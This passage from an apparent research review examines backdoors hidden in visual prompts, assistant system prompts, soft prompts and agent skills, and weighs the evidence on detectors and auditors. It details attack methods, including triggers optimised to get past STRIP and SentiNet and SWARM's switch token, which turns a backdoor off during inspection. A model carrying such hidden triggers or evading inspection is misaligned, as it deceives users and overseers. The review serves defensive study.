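MNTD did far better when Huang and colleagues tested it on CLIP and CIFAR-10. They used 340 clean prompts and 340 poisoned ones. The poisoned prompts covered nine trigger positions, trigger sizes from 1 × 1 to 5 × 5 pixels, and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%. When they trained the meta-classifier on a random 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was 1.0. They then trained it only on the 180 poisoned prompts with the trigger at the bottom right and tested it on the 160 with the trigger elsewhere, which gave an AUROC of 0.995. With 160 prompts of each kind, there are 25,600 pairs of one poisoned and one clean prompt, so the detector ranked about 128 pairs wrongly.

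Only the trigger's position was new in the second test, which Huang and colleagues call the "unknown" scenario. The task, backbone, border shape and general look of the trigger were the same as in training. The result is therefore weak evidence of how MNTD would do on a different kind of trigger or a prompt for another task.

The small network that reads only the prompt was 100% accurate in both tests. This is the most direct evidence that a defender can tell a poisoned pixel border from a clean one without running the backbone. Heat maps showed that the network's decision depended on the whole border for clean prompts, but on a few local areas for poisoned ones. These areas did not coincide with the corner where the trigger goes, so someone who started inspecting the border by eye there would be looking in the wrong place.

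The clean prompts all came from the same dataset and training recipe, and differed only in their random seed. In a two-dimensional plot, they formed a single tight cluster, with the poisoned prompts scattered around it. The network may therefore have learned to recognise prompts made this way and to treat anything else as poisoned. If so, it would also flag a clean prompt trained on other photographs or at another learning rate. Huang and colleagues included no such prompts, so their 100% result does not rule this out.

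### Filtering each image

Huang and colleagues set STRIP's entropy threshold to reject 1% of 2,000 clean images, then tested it on another 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered ones. STRIP let through at most 1.35% of the triggered images. It rejected between 1.15% and 3.65% of the new clean images, more than the intended 1%.

They tested SentiNet on 1,000 images of each kind. It let through no triggered images on ResNet-50, but 35.2% of them on CLIP. In every miss, the Grad-CAM heat map had failed to locate the trigger. SentiNet also rejected roughly one clean image in ten, which many users would find hard to accept.

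Huang and colleagues then looked for a trigger that would get past both filters. They put a 4 × 4 patch in the centre of the image and alternately optimised its pixels and the prompt. On ResNet-50 the ASR dropped to 61.56%, but STRIP now let through 87.20% of triggered images and SentiNet 37.10%. An appendix reports considerably different results for the other backbones.

| Backbone | ASR, fixed trigger | Let through by STRIP | Let through by SentiNet | ASR, optimised trigger | Let through by STRIP | Let through by SentiNet |
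|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.94% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 61.56% | 87.20% | 37.10% |
| BiT-M | 100.00% | 0.00% | 8.30% | 96.40% | 5.00% | 63.80% |
| Instagram | 99.50% | 0.25% | 1.00% | 92.96% | 7.75% | 74.40% |
| CLIP | 99.99% | 1.35% | 35.20% | 99.94% | 3.30% | 99.70% |

STRIP failed only where the attack was weak, so an attacker has to accept a lower success rate to evade it. This makes sense, because a trigger that works only six times in ten on an unblended picture will often stop working on a blended one.

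STRIP stopped 12.8% of the images carrying the optimised trigger on ResNet-50. Even if the attack would have worked on all of them, about 49% of triggered images (the 61.56% success rate minus 12.8%) would still have got past the filter and received the attacker's answer, compared with at most 0.05% for the fixed trigger. An attacker who can submit a picture several times will mind the failures less than one with a single chance. Part of the 61.56% is not due to the backdoor, since the optimised trigger sent 26.6% of images to the target class even with a clean prompt.

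SentiNet did worst on CLIP, where it let through 99.70% of triggered images while the attack was working almost perfectly. Its failures therefore need a different explanation from the one Huang and colleagues suggest in their main text, that an attacker can bypass both filters by making the attack weaker. According to the appendix, Grad-CAM could not accurately locate the optimised trigger. The new trigger differed from the old one in position, size and pattern as well as in strength, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences made the heat map inaccurate.

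Zhang and colleagues' federated attack suggests that an attacker who uses noise instead of a patch may not have to give up much success to escape STRIP. Their noise changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, and the ASR was often above 90%. Yet when they ran STRIP on four datasets and two versions of CLIP, the entropies of clean and triggered images largely overlapped. They say that they crafted the triggered images to imitate the entropy of clean ones, but their training objective doesn't refer to entropy. A simpler explanation is that blending in a second picture weakens faint noise enough to disable it, whereas a high-contrast patch still works. They plot the entropies but give no false acceptance rates, so it's hard to compare the size of STRIP's failure with Huang and colleagues' figures.

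### Are the defences "either ineffective or impractical"?

Huang and colleagues drew this conclusion about everything they tried, including two repair methods, pruning and denoising. It is too harsh a description of the detectors. Neural Cleanse was ineffective, and SentiNet was unreliable on CLIP from the start, but the other three detected the standard attack almost perfectly.

The verdict on STRIP depends on one adapted attack on one backbone. STRIP needs about a hundred extra classifications per image and a supply of clean pictures, which customers who uploaded their own training data already have. On BiT-M, the Instagram network and CLIP, it still stopped more than 92% of triggered images after the attacker optimised the trigger. It therefore gave users of those backbones a working filter against every patch trigger that Huang and colleagues tested it on.

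The objection to MNTD and the prompt-only network is that customers who bought a prompt to avoid training one would have to train many. Both need about 60 training prompts for stable results; with fewer, the results varied a lot between repeated runs. One CIFAR-10 prompt took around 7 hours to train on Huang and colleagues' cluster, so training 60 one after another would take about 420 hours, or seventeen and a half days.

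Huang and colleagues also tested both detectors against an adapted attack with optimised triggers, using 180 prompts of each kind, and again got perfect scores. For the "unknown" scenario, though, they had to train MNTD on six trigger positions because one was no longer enough. These runs apparently used CLIP, like the main ones, and the optimised trigger is not weak on CLIP. So there is no result for either detector on the ResNet-50 prompt that got past STRIP. They also did not try an attacker's obvious next step, adding a term to the training objective that keeps the poisoned prompt close to a clean one.

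### Training one detector for everyone

The objection about training time depends on every customer training their own detector. A platform that hosts prompts could train one and run it on each upload. Divided among 1,000 customers, the 420 hours of training comes to about 25 minutes each, and checking a prompt with the small network takes almost no time.

However, a platform would receive prompts for many tasks and backbones, and Huang and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on one of each. If every combination needed its own 60 prompts, covering just their three datasets and four backbones would take about 5,000 hours at the training times they report. Prompts made to order are even harder to cover, because the platform may have no images from the customer's task. The objection about training time is therefore answered only if a detector trained on some prompts also works on others.

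In *SABRE-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) also studied federated prompt learning, with a quarter of the participants malicious, and their results are somewhat encouraging. They trained a detector once, on clean and triggered pictures of everyday objects, and then used it unchanged on flowers, pets, textures, aircraft and food. Without a defence, between 16.3% and 93.9% of triggered images got the attacker's answer, depending on the dataset. With the detector, the range was 1.1% to 7.6%, and benign accuracy hardly changed. They attribute this to the frozen image encoder, because the trigger shifts its output in a consistent way, whatever the picture shows.

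Their setting was easier than a platform's in several ways. The detector examines the encoder's outputs for the participants' training images, including triggered ones, whereas a platform that receives a finished prompt has no triggered images to examine. The server also assumes an upper limit on the number of malicious participants and excludes that many of the most suspicious ones in each round, so it never has to decide whether a particular prompt is poisoned. Since the detector was trained and tested on the same type of noise trigger, the results show that it works on new datasets but don't show whether it works on new attacks.

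Detectors may not carry over to new attacks. In *BadBone*, Yang and colleagues trained 50 MNTD meta-classifiers on 400 example models with varied triggers, then tested them on models with a poisoned backbone. Of the meta-classifiers, 98% and 100% flagged the two BiT-M models, but only 2% to 40% flagged each of the four ResNet models. This was not a test of poisoned prompts, because the backdoor was in the backbone, but it shows that a trained detector can do badly on an attack that was missing from its examples.

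*ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a more specific problem for detectors that read only the prompt. The attacker, one of 20 participants in federated training, first optimises the trigger alone to push pictures towards the target class in the frozen CLIP model. On one dataset, this trigger achieved an average ASR of 49.75% without a poisoned prompt and 90.36% with one. Because the trigger already produces much of the effect, the prompt needs to change less. When Zhai and colleagues plotted the participants' prompts, those from earlier attacks were clear outliers, while theirs lay almost at the centre of the honest group. The attack's average ASR was at least 96.63% under each of the nine rules they tested for combining prompts, most of which filter out or limit unusual contributions.

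A trained detector might still separate the groups, because the plot shows only two dimensions and a detector could use all of a prompt's numbers. Huang and colleagues' network caught prompts trained with optimised triggers, although a pixel border gives a detector much more data than a few text vectors do. Zhai and colleagues didn't test a trained classifier, so the question is open.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested a way to detect backdoors in adapters, small files of weight changes that people share to customise language models. They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers describing its weight matrices and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier was 100% accurate on unseen adapters in three model families, with tasks ranging from question answering to code. The check never runs the model, so a site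 could apply it to thousands of uploads. Platforms might hope to screen prompts as effectively, but adapters change the model's weights, and a prompt may not leave such a clear trace.

The false alarm rate also matters more at this scale. Huang and colleagues' prompt-only network raised no false alarms on the 160 clean prompts in its "unknown" test, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, again at 95% confidence. A platform that screened 10,000 clean prompts could therefore wrongly flag up to 190, and if real attacks are rare, most alarms would be false.

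*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does not require training prompts. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches for a trigger for each class, but it allows small changes to every pixel rather than looking for a small patch. It then scores each class by how often the reconstructed trigger works and how clearly the target class outscores the others. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled images, which need not come from the customer's task. After one pass through these images, it caught 94% of poisoned models.

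The method also suits prompts that have no fixed values to inspect. In some versions of CLIP, a small extra network produces a new text prompt for each picture. *BadCLIP* (2023) attacks these versions with a trigger that affects the image and text sides together. According to *CLIP-Inspector*, the trigger changes the image's representation only slightly, and the extra network amplifies the change. A detector that reads a finished prompt has no fixed prompt to read here, but a trigger search can run on the complete system. *CLIP-Inspector* still produces some false positives and does worse when the classes look alike, as with breeds or aircraft models. Its developers have not tested it on triggers that are ordinary objects or scenes.

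## Tests on the prompts of language models

A backdoor rule in a system prompt is written in plain language, so it should be easier to find than one in a pixel border. Researchers have tested defences for the platform's operator, who can read the rule, and for users, who usually cannot.

Most of this work builds on Zhang and colleagues, who in 2024 were the first to attack custom assistants through their instructions. They tried three triggers (the word "cf", an opening subordinate clause, and a topic) on six language models. The stronger models followed the hidden rule more reliably. On a task with 14 classes, the word trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time on GPT-4, but only 57% to 89% of the time on the small Llama 2, depending on the target class. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's developer cannot easily train this weakness away, because the model follows the hidden rule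 as it would any other instruction.

They also added a rule to the public prompt of a real custom assistant, All-around Writer, telling it to refuse any message containing "cf". The assistant refused 85% of such messages, and its summaries of ordinary dialogues scored almost the same as before.

### Checking the user's message

A user who cannot see the prompt can still run ONION, which looks for words that make a text less natural, on each message before sending it. Zhang and colleagues set it to pick out the top 10% of outlier words. It caught the trigger word, "cf", in 96% to 97% of news items, encyclopedia entries and product reviews, in 79% of sentences from film reviews, and in only 25% of text messages. A likely reason it did worse on text messages than on film sentences is that text messages are full of abbreviations that look as odd as "cf". Length doesn't explain the gap, because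 both average about 20 words.

ONION's detection rate fell to between 10% and 22% when the trigger was the subordinate clause. If the setting means a tenth of the words in each message, this is not much better than picking words at random, which would hit any given word about 10% of the time. With a topic trigger, there is nothing for ONION to find. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* that perplexity checks also miss writing-style triggers.

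### Asking a language model to read the prompt

The platform's operator can search the prompt for the rule. Zhang and colleagues took 198 real prompts from OpenAI's store of custom assistants and inserted the same rule into each, again to refuse any message containing "cf". They had four language models audit each prompt with and without the rule. In the first test, the models judged the intent of the prompt as a whole. In the second, they checked whether any single sentence was meant to manipulate the output under certain conditions.

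| Auditor | Caught, whole prompt | False alarms, whole prompt | Caught, by sentence | False alarms, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 64.1% | 47.0% | 69.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral | 52.5% | 21.7% | 72.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 25.3% | 100% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 25.3% | 100% | 7.7% |

Every auditor did better on both measures when it checked prompts sentence by sentence. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests why. They hid a rule in a 1,084-word prompt and asked GPT-4 what the prompt was for. GPT-4 answered that the prompt promoted an AI company, which was true of nearly all the text. It did not mention the rule, although it followed the rule every time when it ran with the same prompt.

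The two perfect scores are weak evidence about other attacks, because the auditors saw the same rule 198 times. For the whole-prompt test, Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the platform already knew the rule and that the attacker had reused it. They describe the result as an upper bound on what a platform could achieve.

They consider even the best audit impractical because it raises too many false alarms. Across OpenAI's 3 million custom assistants, a false-alarm rate of 5.8% would mean 174,000 assistants wrongly flagged. That rate was measured on only 198 clean prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, or 90,000 to 300,000 assistants. If one assistant in a thousand had a backdoor and the audit caught all 3,000, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be genuine at the 5.8% rate.

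This rules out removing every flagged assistant automatically, but it is a weaker objection to using the audit to choose which prompts a person should read. Zhang and colleagues cite reading speeds of 170 to 280 words per minute, at which a 1,084-word prompt takes four to six minutes. Reading 174,000 prompts of that length would keep six to nine people busy for a year, compared with roughly 100 to 160 people for all 3 million. The sentence-level audit could also point to the suspicious sentence, so the reviewer might not need to read the rest. These reviews would be expensive, but a large platform could afford them. However, an approval covers only the text that the reviewer saw.

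### Auditors in 2026

Language models have improved a great deal since those tests, but so have the attacks. According to *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, current auditors caught the older, explicit attacks but missed many refined ones.

The largest recent tests are of agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads when a task calls for them. Like a custom assistant's prompt, a skill is text from a stranger that the model treats as guidance. These tests are indirect evidence about backdoor defences, because most malicious skills do harm whenever the agent uses them, not only after a secret trigger. But auditors of skills similarly have to tell a harmful instruction from the many legitimate ones around it.

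For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They generated most of the malicious skills, keeping only those whose attack worked when a real agent ran them in a sealed test environment. They ran 12 scanner configurations on the collection. The table shows three that use a language model and, for comparison, one of those scanners running only its fixed rules.

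| Scanner | Attacks missed | Missed when the attack is in the written instructions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with GPT-5.4 mini | 7.3% | 16.9% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, with GPT-5.4 mini | 13.4% | 25.2% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 64.4% | 81.3% | 9.6% |

All four scanners missed a larger share of attacks when the harm lay in the written instructions. Malicious code has to open a file or contact a server at some point, and a scanner can recognise that step. A sentence that changes what the agent tells the user involves no such step. Guo and colleagues' category for instructions that put biased or false content into the agent's answers is the closest match to a prompt backdoor that makes a classifier give the wrong label. AI-Infra-Guard caught only 35.8% of these attacks, and Cisco's scanner with the language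 model caught 32.1%. Sentry's scanner caught more than 91% of every type of attack, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the benign skills.

Guo and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the fact that legitimate skills also assign the agent a role, restrict its answers, install software and request passwords. The scanners must therefore judge whether an instruction serves the skill's advertised purpose, which they do unreliably. None of the three scanners that use a language model came close to the 5.8% of Zhang and colleagues' best audit, but that audit looked for one simple pattern.

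A detector that treats any instruction as suspicious is useless on text made of instructions. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) tested PromptLocate, a tool built to find commands that an attacker has inserted into other text, on the short descriptions that an agent reads to learn what each of its tools does. PromptLocate flagged every benign description. Scanners that match patterns also flag benign text when it contains security vocabulary. In *SkillGate* (2026), two such scanners flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of 1,500 benign skill files.

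Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't always help. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. With fixed rules, it caught 91% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 33 of the benign ones. With Qwen3 8B, a model small enough to run locally, it caught 85% and wrongly flagged 40. Guo and colleagues got much better results from the same product with a stronger model, although the skills and alarm settings also differed. A platform therefore has to measure error rates for the combination of scanner, model and settings it plans to use.

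Platforms could instead train a classifier on examples. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that trained classifiers were good at detecting malicious tool descriptions. No single word or feature identified these descriptions, and the classifiers had to use the whole context. The developers' scanner was less effective on skills, and they concluded that it needed to be trained on examples of skills.

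In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how badly such classifiers can do on unfamiliar material. They combined 9,740 skills from public collections and trained three simple text classifiers. When they split the skills at random into training and test sets, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of the benign skills. On collections excluded from training, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the benign ones (340 of 545). It had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as malicious. Huang and colleagues' detector for pixel borders could have the same fault.

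In *AISPA*, Lin and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding human review. Claude Opus 4.6 first flagged possibly problematic instructions. Trained annotators then rejected weak proposals and added any instructions the model had missed, and an instruction kept the label only if three experts all agreed. This is slow, so it suits a few hundred important products better than millions of small ones. The rules would need changing for backdoors, because the audit skips instructions that define a product's basic function. In a prompt for sorting reviews, "if the sentence contains cf, classify it as negative" could be mistaken for one.

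### Defences for users who cannot read the prompt

Users can also try to cancel a hidden rule by adding their own instruction. Zhang and colleagues put a sentence before each input telling the model to ignore the "Special Instruction" and concentrate on the task. The effect depended on the model and the trigger. With the word trigger on GPT-3.5, the attack success rate only fell from 99.8% to 98.5%. With the topic trigger, they report that the average rate on the models other than GPT-4 fell from 98.0% to 61.7%. But their main results for the same setting give undefended rates of 49% to 87.5% on those models, which can't average 98.0%, so it is unclear how much the sentence helped.

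The test also gave the user an unrealistic advantage, because "Special Instruction" was the exact heading that Zhang and colleagues had placed above the backdoor rule. A real user would not know the heading, and an attacker could leave it out.

Earlier work on backdoors in a model's weights had already shown how hard it is to write a prompt that defends against them. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) could remove such a backdoor with 500 steps of further training but found no successful defence that used prompts alone. Showing the model worked examples that contained the trigger and had correct labels helped somewhat, but this requires knowing the trigger.

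Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *SLIP*, designed a defence for users who know neither the trigger nor the attacker's chosen answer. It is a long message that makes the model reach its answer by another route:

1. The model lists the phrases in the text that matter for the task.
2. It scores each phrase from 0 to 100 on a scale divided among the possible labels. For film reviews, scores below 50 mean negative and the rest mean positive.
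3. It discards phrases whose scores are far from the average.
4. It averages the remaining scores and gives the label for that part of the scale.

Suppose a lukewarm but positive review contains "mostly enjoyable", which scores 70, and "decent cast", which scores 62. It also contains the trigger "cf", which the hidden rule ties to the negative label and which scores 2. The average is about 45, which is negative. Without the "cf" score, the average is 66, so the review gets its correct label. The method relies on a finding by Wu and colleagues that a model with the hidden rule gives the trigger a score in the range of the attacker's label, even when the trigger's meaning is unrelated to that label.

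They tested this on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3. Without a defence, the average ASR was 90.2%. Asking the model to reason step by step only lowered it to 85.0%, and asking it to check its own reasoning lowered it to 63.2%. SLIP brought it down to 21.1%, but accuracy on clean inputs fell from 84.0% to 75.3%. When the message also included one clean example per label, the ASR was 25.1% and accuracy rose to 87.2%. The averages hide large differences between triggers, which become clear when the results are grouped by type:

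| Trigger | Average ASR with ONION | Average ASR with SLIP and clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Subordinate clause | 94.3% | 50.6% |
| Topic | 80.3% | 4.8% |
| BadChain, which plants an extra reasoning step in the prompt's worked examples | 23.3% | 9.6% |

When the trigger was an odd word, the much simpler ONION did as well as SLIP. SLIP did better against topic triggers, which makes sense if its list of phrases makes the model weigh a review's wording rather than its subject. Subordinate-clause triggers remained the hardest to defend against, and the attack still worked about half the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the attack itself, because the rewriting that adds the clause also shortens the text. In one dataset, the average length fell from 94 words to 25, which leaves fewer ordinary phrases to outweigh the trigger.

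SLIP needs a fixed list of possible answers, so Wu and colleagues tested it only on classification and multiple-choice questions. There is no such list when a user asks a chatbot for a summary or advice. SLIP also doesn't show whether the prompt contains a backdoor, so a user who gets the right answers still can't tell whether the assistant is honest.

### Soft prompts

A user can download a soft prompt in full but cannot read it. Two attack papers from 2022, *PPT* and *BadPrompt*, introduced backdoors hidden in soft prompts. There is much less evidence on inspecting soft prompts than on inspecting written ones, and most of it comes from related problems.

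One way to audit a soft prompt is to translate each of its vectors into the nearest real word and give the result to a language model. When Lester and colleagues translated prompts this way, they could make little sense of anything except the names of the answer classes. A backdoored prompt for sorting reviews might therefore translate into "positive", "negative" and a few unrelated words, as a clean one would. The backdoor's rule could be in the difference between each vector and its nearest word, which the translation discards.

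A defender could instead train a detector on the raw numbers of many clean and backdoored prompts, as Huang and colleagues did for pixel borders. A short soft prompt would give the detector fewer numbers to learn from, and the detector might also flag unfamiliar kinds of clean prompts.

Testing the prompt by running it is more promising, at least for simple triggers. With a vocabulary of 30,000 entries, the user could insert each one into 20 clean sentences and look for an entry that makes the model give nearly all of them the same label. That takes 600,000 runs, which is feasible on a small model. But a two-word trigger would need 18 billion runs, and trying lists of words would not cover triggers that are sentence structures or topics. To find longer trigger phrases, the user would have to rely on searches such as PICCOLO and DBS.

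An operator can find a topic trigger in a written prompt by reading one sentence, but the owner of a soft prompt would have to think of the topic and then test it.

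## Tests in which the backdoor is switched off during inspection

A provider who hosts a model can switch off a prompt backdoor before an inspection and switch it back on afterwards. Yang and colleagues designed their switch-token attack, SWARM, to do this, and found that the detectors they tried could not catch it. However, they ran those detectors only while the backdoor was off, and they had trained the model to behave normally in that state.

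### Training one model for two modes

SWARM has three learned parts. The ordinary prompt *P* consists of 50 vectors, and the switch token *S* is a single additional vector. The trigger δ is a faint noise pattern that covers the whole picture and changes each pixel by at most 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The backbone, a vision transformer, stays frozen.

Three loss terms shape these parts. The clean loss sets the behaviour without the switch token:

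clean loss(*P*, δ) = average of [ℓ(*P*, *x*, *y*) + ℓ(*P*, *x* + δ, *y*)]

Here ℓ(*P*, *x*, *y*) is the classification error on an image *x* with correct label *y* when the backbone runs with the prompt *P*. The first half is ordinary prompt training. In the second half, the image contains the trigger but keeps its correct label, so the provider trains the model to ignore the trigger in clean mode.

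The backdoor loss sets the behaviour with the switch token attached:

backdoor loss(*S*, δ) = average of [ℓ(*P*, *S*, *x*, *y*) + ℓ(*P*, *S*, *x* + δ, *t*)]

The attacker's class *t* now replaces the correct label on triggered images. The ordinary prompt stays fixed during this step, so learning the backdoor cannot affect clean mode. The trigger changes in both steps because it has to make the model predict *t* when the switch token is present, without affecting predictions when the token is absent.

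The last term, cross-mode feature distillation, compares what the backbone computes for a clean image with and without the switch token:

distillation loss(*S*) = average of ‖*F*(*P*, *x*) − *F*(*P*, *S*, *x*)‖

*F* is the list of numbers that the backbone passes to its final classification layer. Keeping the two lists close means attaching the token changes little for ordinary images. Yang and colleagues give this term a weight of 100. Each training step first updates *P* and δ with the clean loss, then *S* and δ with the other two losses.

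Yang and colleagues also removed these components one at a time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a version without the switch token had a benign accuracy of only 36.64% and an ASR of 66.38%, as one would expect when one fixed prompt has to produce two different labels for the same triggered image. Without the distillation term, the ASR was still 98.09%, but benign accuracy in backdoor mode fell from 76.36% to 69.75%. The distillation term therefore mainly helps hide the switch from a customer who monitors accuracy on ordinary images.

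The trigger also has to be learned. With fixed random noise instead, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 was still 86.72%, but benign accuracy in backdoor mode fell to 28.21%. This is probably because the model could not reliably distinguish images with the noise from clean ones, so the switch token affected clean images too.

### How the model behaves in each mode

The main experiment covered 17 image classification tasks, with 1,000 labelled images each for training and validation. The images included everyday photographs, medical and satellite pictures, and computer-generated scenes in which the model has to judge positions or angles. The table gives averages over all 17 tasks.

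| | Benign accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without an attack | 61.48% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SWARM in clean mode | 61.50% | 60.82% | See below |
| SWARM in backdoor mode | 59.95% | Not reported | 97.90% |

The accuracies are low because some of the tasks are hard. On one of them, accuracy was only 11.96% even with the prompt that had no attack. The attack was consistent, and its lowest ASR was 95.11%, on a set of textures. It also worked on two other backbones, with ASRs on CIFAR-100 of 97.66% for Swin and 96.64% for ConvNeXt.

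An appendix reports an I-ASR of 11.87%, which appears to be the share of images classified as the target class when the image trigger is present without the switch token. Even without the trigger, a perfect classifier would put about 10.5% of images in the target class, averaged over the 17 tasks, if each task's images were spread evenly over its classes. If that reading of I-ASR is right, the trigger has almost no effect in clean mode.

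Yang and colleagues' statement that triggered images do not reduce accuracy in this mode is true on average but not on every task. On KITTI, a set of photographs taken from a car, clean-mode accuracy fell from 69.20% on ordinary images to 62.59% on triggered ones. A customer could use this gap to detect the backdoor only if they already had the trigger, and even then it would look like the effect of slightly noisy images.

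The clean loss also makes incidents harder to investigate. If a customer notices a wrong answer and resubmits the image the next day, after the provider has removed the switch token, the model will probably classify it correctly. The customer may then attribute the error to a temporary fault.

### Detectors run in clean mode

For the detection tests, Yang and colleagues used 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered images from each of four datasets: CIFAR-100, Caltech101 (objects), EuroSAT (satellite pictures) and DMLab (scenes from a computer game). They ran each detector with SWARM in clean mode and then measured the attack success rate in backdoor mode.

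The SWARM paper compares its attack with four older ones, adapted so that only the prompt could be trained. BadNets adds a patch, Blended overlays a faint picture, WaNet warps the image slightly, and ISSBA hides a different noise pattern in each image. None of these four has a switch, so their backdoors were active while the detectors ran.

| Detector | SWARM, backdoor off | Older attacks, backdoor on |
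|---|---|---|
| Scale-Up | AUROC 0.4905, ASR-D 61.75% | WaNet had about the same AUROC, the others a higher one; every ASR-D was at least 20 points lower |
| TeCo | Usually the lowest AUROC and highest ASR-D of the five attacks | ISSBA's ASR-D was about 12 points lower |
| STRIP | False acceptance rate about 97% | False acceptance rates from 45% for BadNets to 94% for WaNet |
| Patch processing | AUROC 0.5003, ASR-D 58.48% | AUROC 0.49 to 0.59, ASR-D 37% to 45% |

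Patch processing is a detector designed for vision transformers. It removes or rearranges the patches of an image and checks how the label responds.

A detector that ignores the image and flags 5% of all images at random has a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 95%, because it misses 95% of triggered images. Yang and colleagues set STRIP to a false rejection rate of 5% and found that it accepted about 97% of triggered images, so it did no better than random flagging. The small difference of two points may come from the threshold, since a threshold chosen on one batch of images rarely fits another exactly. In Huang and colleagues' tests, STRIP missed its intended false rejection rate by up to 2.65 points.

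The AUROCs show the same result, with Scale-Up and patch processing both scoring close to 0.5, which is chance. With 3,000 images of each kind, the score on a single dataset typically varies by about 0.007 through chance alone.

These results are expected when the trigger has no effect on the model. STRIP, for instance, relies on the trigger to keep the predicted label fixed, but in clean mode the trigger does not do this because the clean loss has trained the model to classify triggered images by their content. A detector that separated triggered images from clean ones would have to be detecting the noise itself or some imperfection in the clean-mode training.

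Yang and colleagues' experiment supports the conclusion that STRIP does not find SWARM's backdoor when it is off, but not their broader claim that SWARM has a "perfect ability to avoid STRIP's detection". A model with no backdoor would give a similar score, so the experiment does not measure how STRIP would perform with the switch token attached.

The comparison with the older attacks is misleading for the same reason, because the detectors had an active backdoor to find in those attacks but none in SWARM. The older attacks still give a rough idea of how well detectors work on active prompt backdoors, and the results are not encouraging. Patch processing was barely better than chance on any of them. STRIP let through 45% of BadNets images, compared with at most 1.35% for Huang and colleagues' standard patch trigger. Part of this gap may be because BadNets was the weaker attack. Its average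 ASR on these four datasets was about 84%, so some of the accepted images would not have produced the attacker's answer anyway.

### The missing test

A test of a switchable backdoor can vary the mode during the inspection and the mode during the attack, which gives four combinations.

| | Attack in clean mode | Attack in backdoor mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection in clean mode** | No active backdoor to find, and the attack fails | SWARM's published detection tests |
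| **Inspection in backdoor mode** | The detector may find a backdoor that is off when the attack comes | No published result for SWARM has come to light |

A detector's suspicion scores depend only on the mode during the inspection, and the ASR without a filter depends only on the mode during the attack. Filling the bottom row would therefore take only one more run of each detector on the same images with one extra vector attached, and Yang and colleagues already had everything they needed to do this.

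The result would change what customers should do. If the detectors work in backdoor mode, the provider can avoid detection only by switching the backdoor off before each inspection, so an unexpected inspection could find it. If the detectors fail in backdoor mode too, inspecting more often with the same methods will not help.

STRIP might well fail against SWARM, since it already struggled in *BadPromptFL* with noise of up to 8 brightness steps, and SWARM's noise is limited to 4. Scale-Up might do better, since multiplying the pixel values also strengthens the noise, at least until the pixels reach their maximum. Blur and compression might remove faint noise that survives a change in contrast, and TeCo is designed to detect this kind of unevenness. These are only guesses, and the attack's training may have made the trigger more or less robust than expected.

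Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Functional Fusion*, use SWARM as one of the baselines for a newer attack called VIPER. They criticise the switch token for needing extra loss terms to preserve benign accuracy, which is consistent with the drop that Yang and colleagues saw without the distillation term. Their main claim about defences does not supply the missing result, because it concerns pruning the attack's own parameters, which is a removal method.

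In VIPER, the trigger sets off the malicious behaviour without any action by a provider. A small network reads the backbone's intermediate features and generates new prompt vectors for every image. These vectors help with the task on ordinary images and force the attacker's class on triggered ones. Liu and colleagues imagine a victim who downloads the network as a plug-in advertised as improving accuracy. The backdoor can be triggered whenever the victim inspects the network, although a test on ordinary images alone may not set it off.

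### What ASR-D counts

To calculate ASR-D, Yang and colleagues keep only the samples that the detector classifies as clean and measure how often the attack succeeds on those in backdoor mode. Read literally, this means

ASR-D = successful attacks among accepted triggered images / accepted triggered images

For SWARM, ASR-D should be close to the ordinary ASR. In clean mode the detector gets no information about the trigger, so the images it accepts are roughly a random sample of the triggered ones. The ordinary ASR averages 96.9% on the four datasets, but the reported ASR-D with Scale-Up is only 61.75%.

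The literal definition could produce such a low figure only in an extreme case. The attack fails on about 3.1% of triggered images. For those failures to make up 38.25% of the accepted images, Scale-Up would have to accept at most about 8% of all triggered images, including every failure. With an AUROC near 0.5, it would then also reject most clean images.

A more plausible explanation is that blocked images stay in the denominator and count as failed attacks:

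ASR-D = successful attacks among accepted triggered images / all triggered images

If Scale-Up accepts 1,912 of 3,000 triggered images and the attack succeeds on 1,852 of those, the first formula gives 96.9%. The second gives 61.7%, which is almost exactly the reported value.

The results for patch processing can be used to check the second formula. If it is right, dividing ASR-D by the ordinary ASR gives the approximate share of triggered images that the detector let through. The ordinary ASRs in the table are averages over the same four datasets.

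| Attack | AUROC | Ordinary ASR | ASR-D | Implied share let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.567 | 83.9% | 37.8% | 45% |
| Blended | 0.570 | 83.9% | 44.9% | 54% |
| WaNet | 0.492 | 58.9% | 37.1% | 63% |
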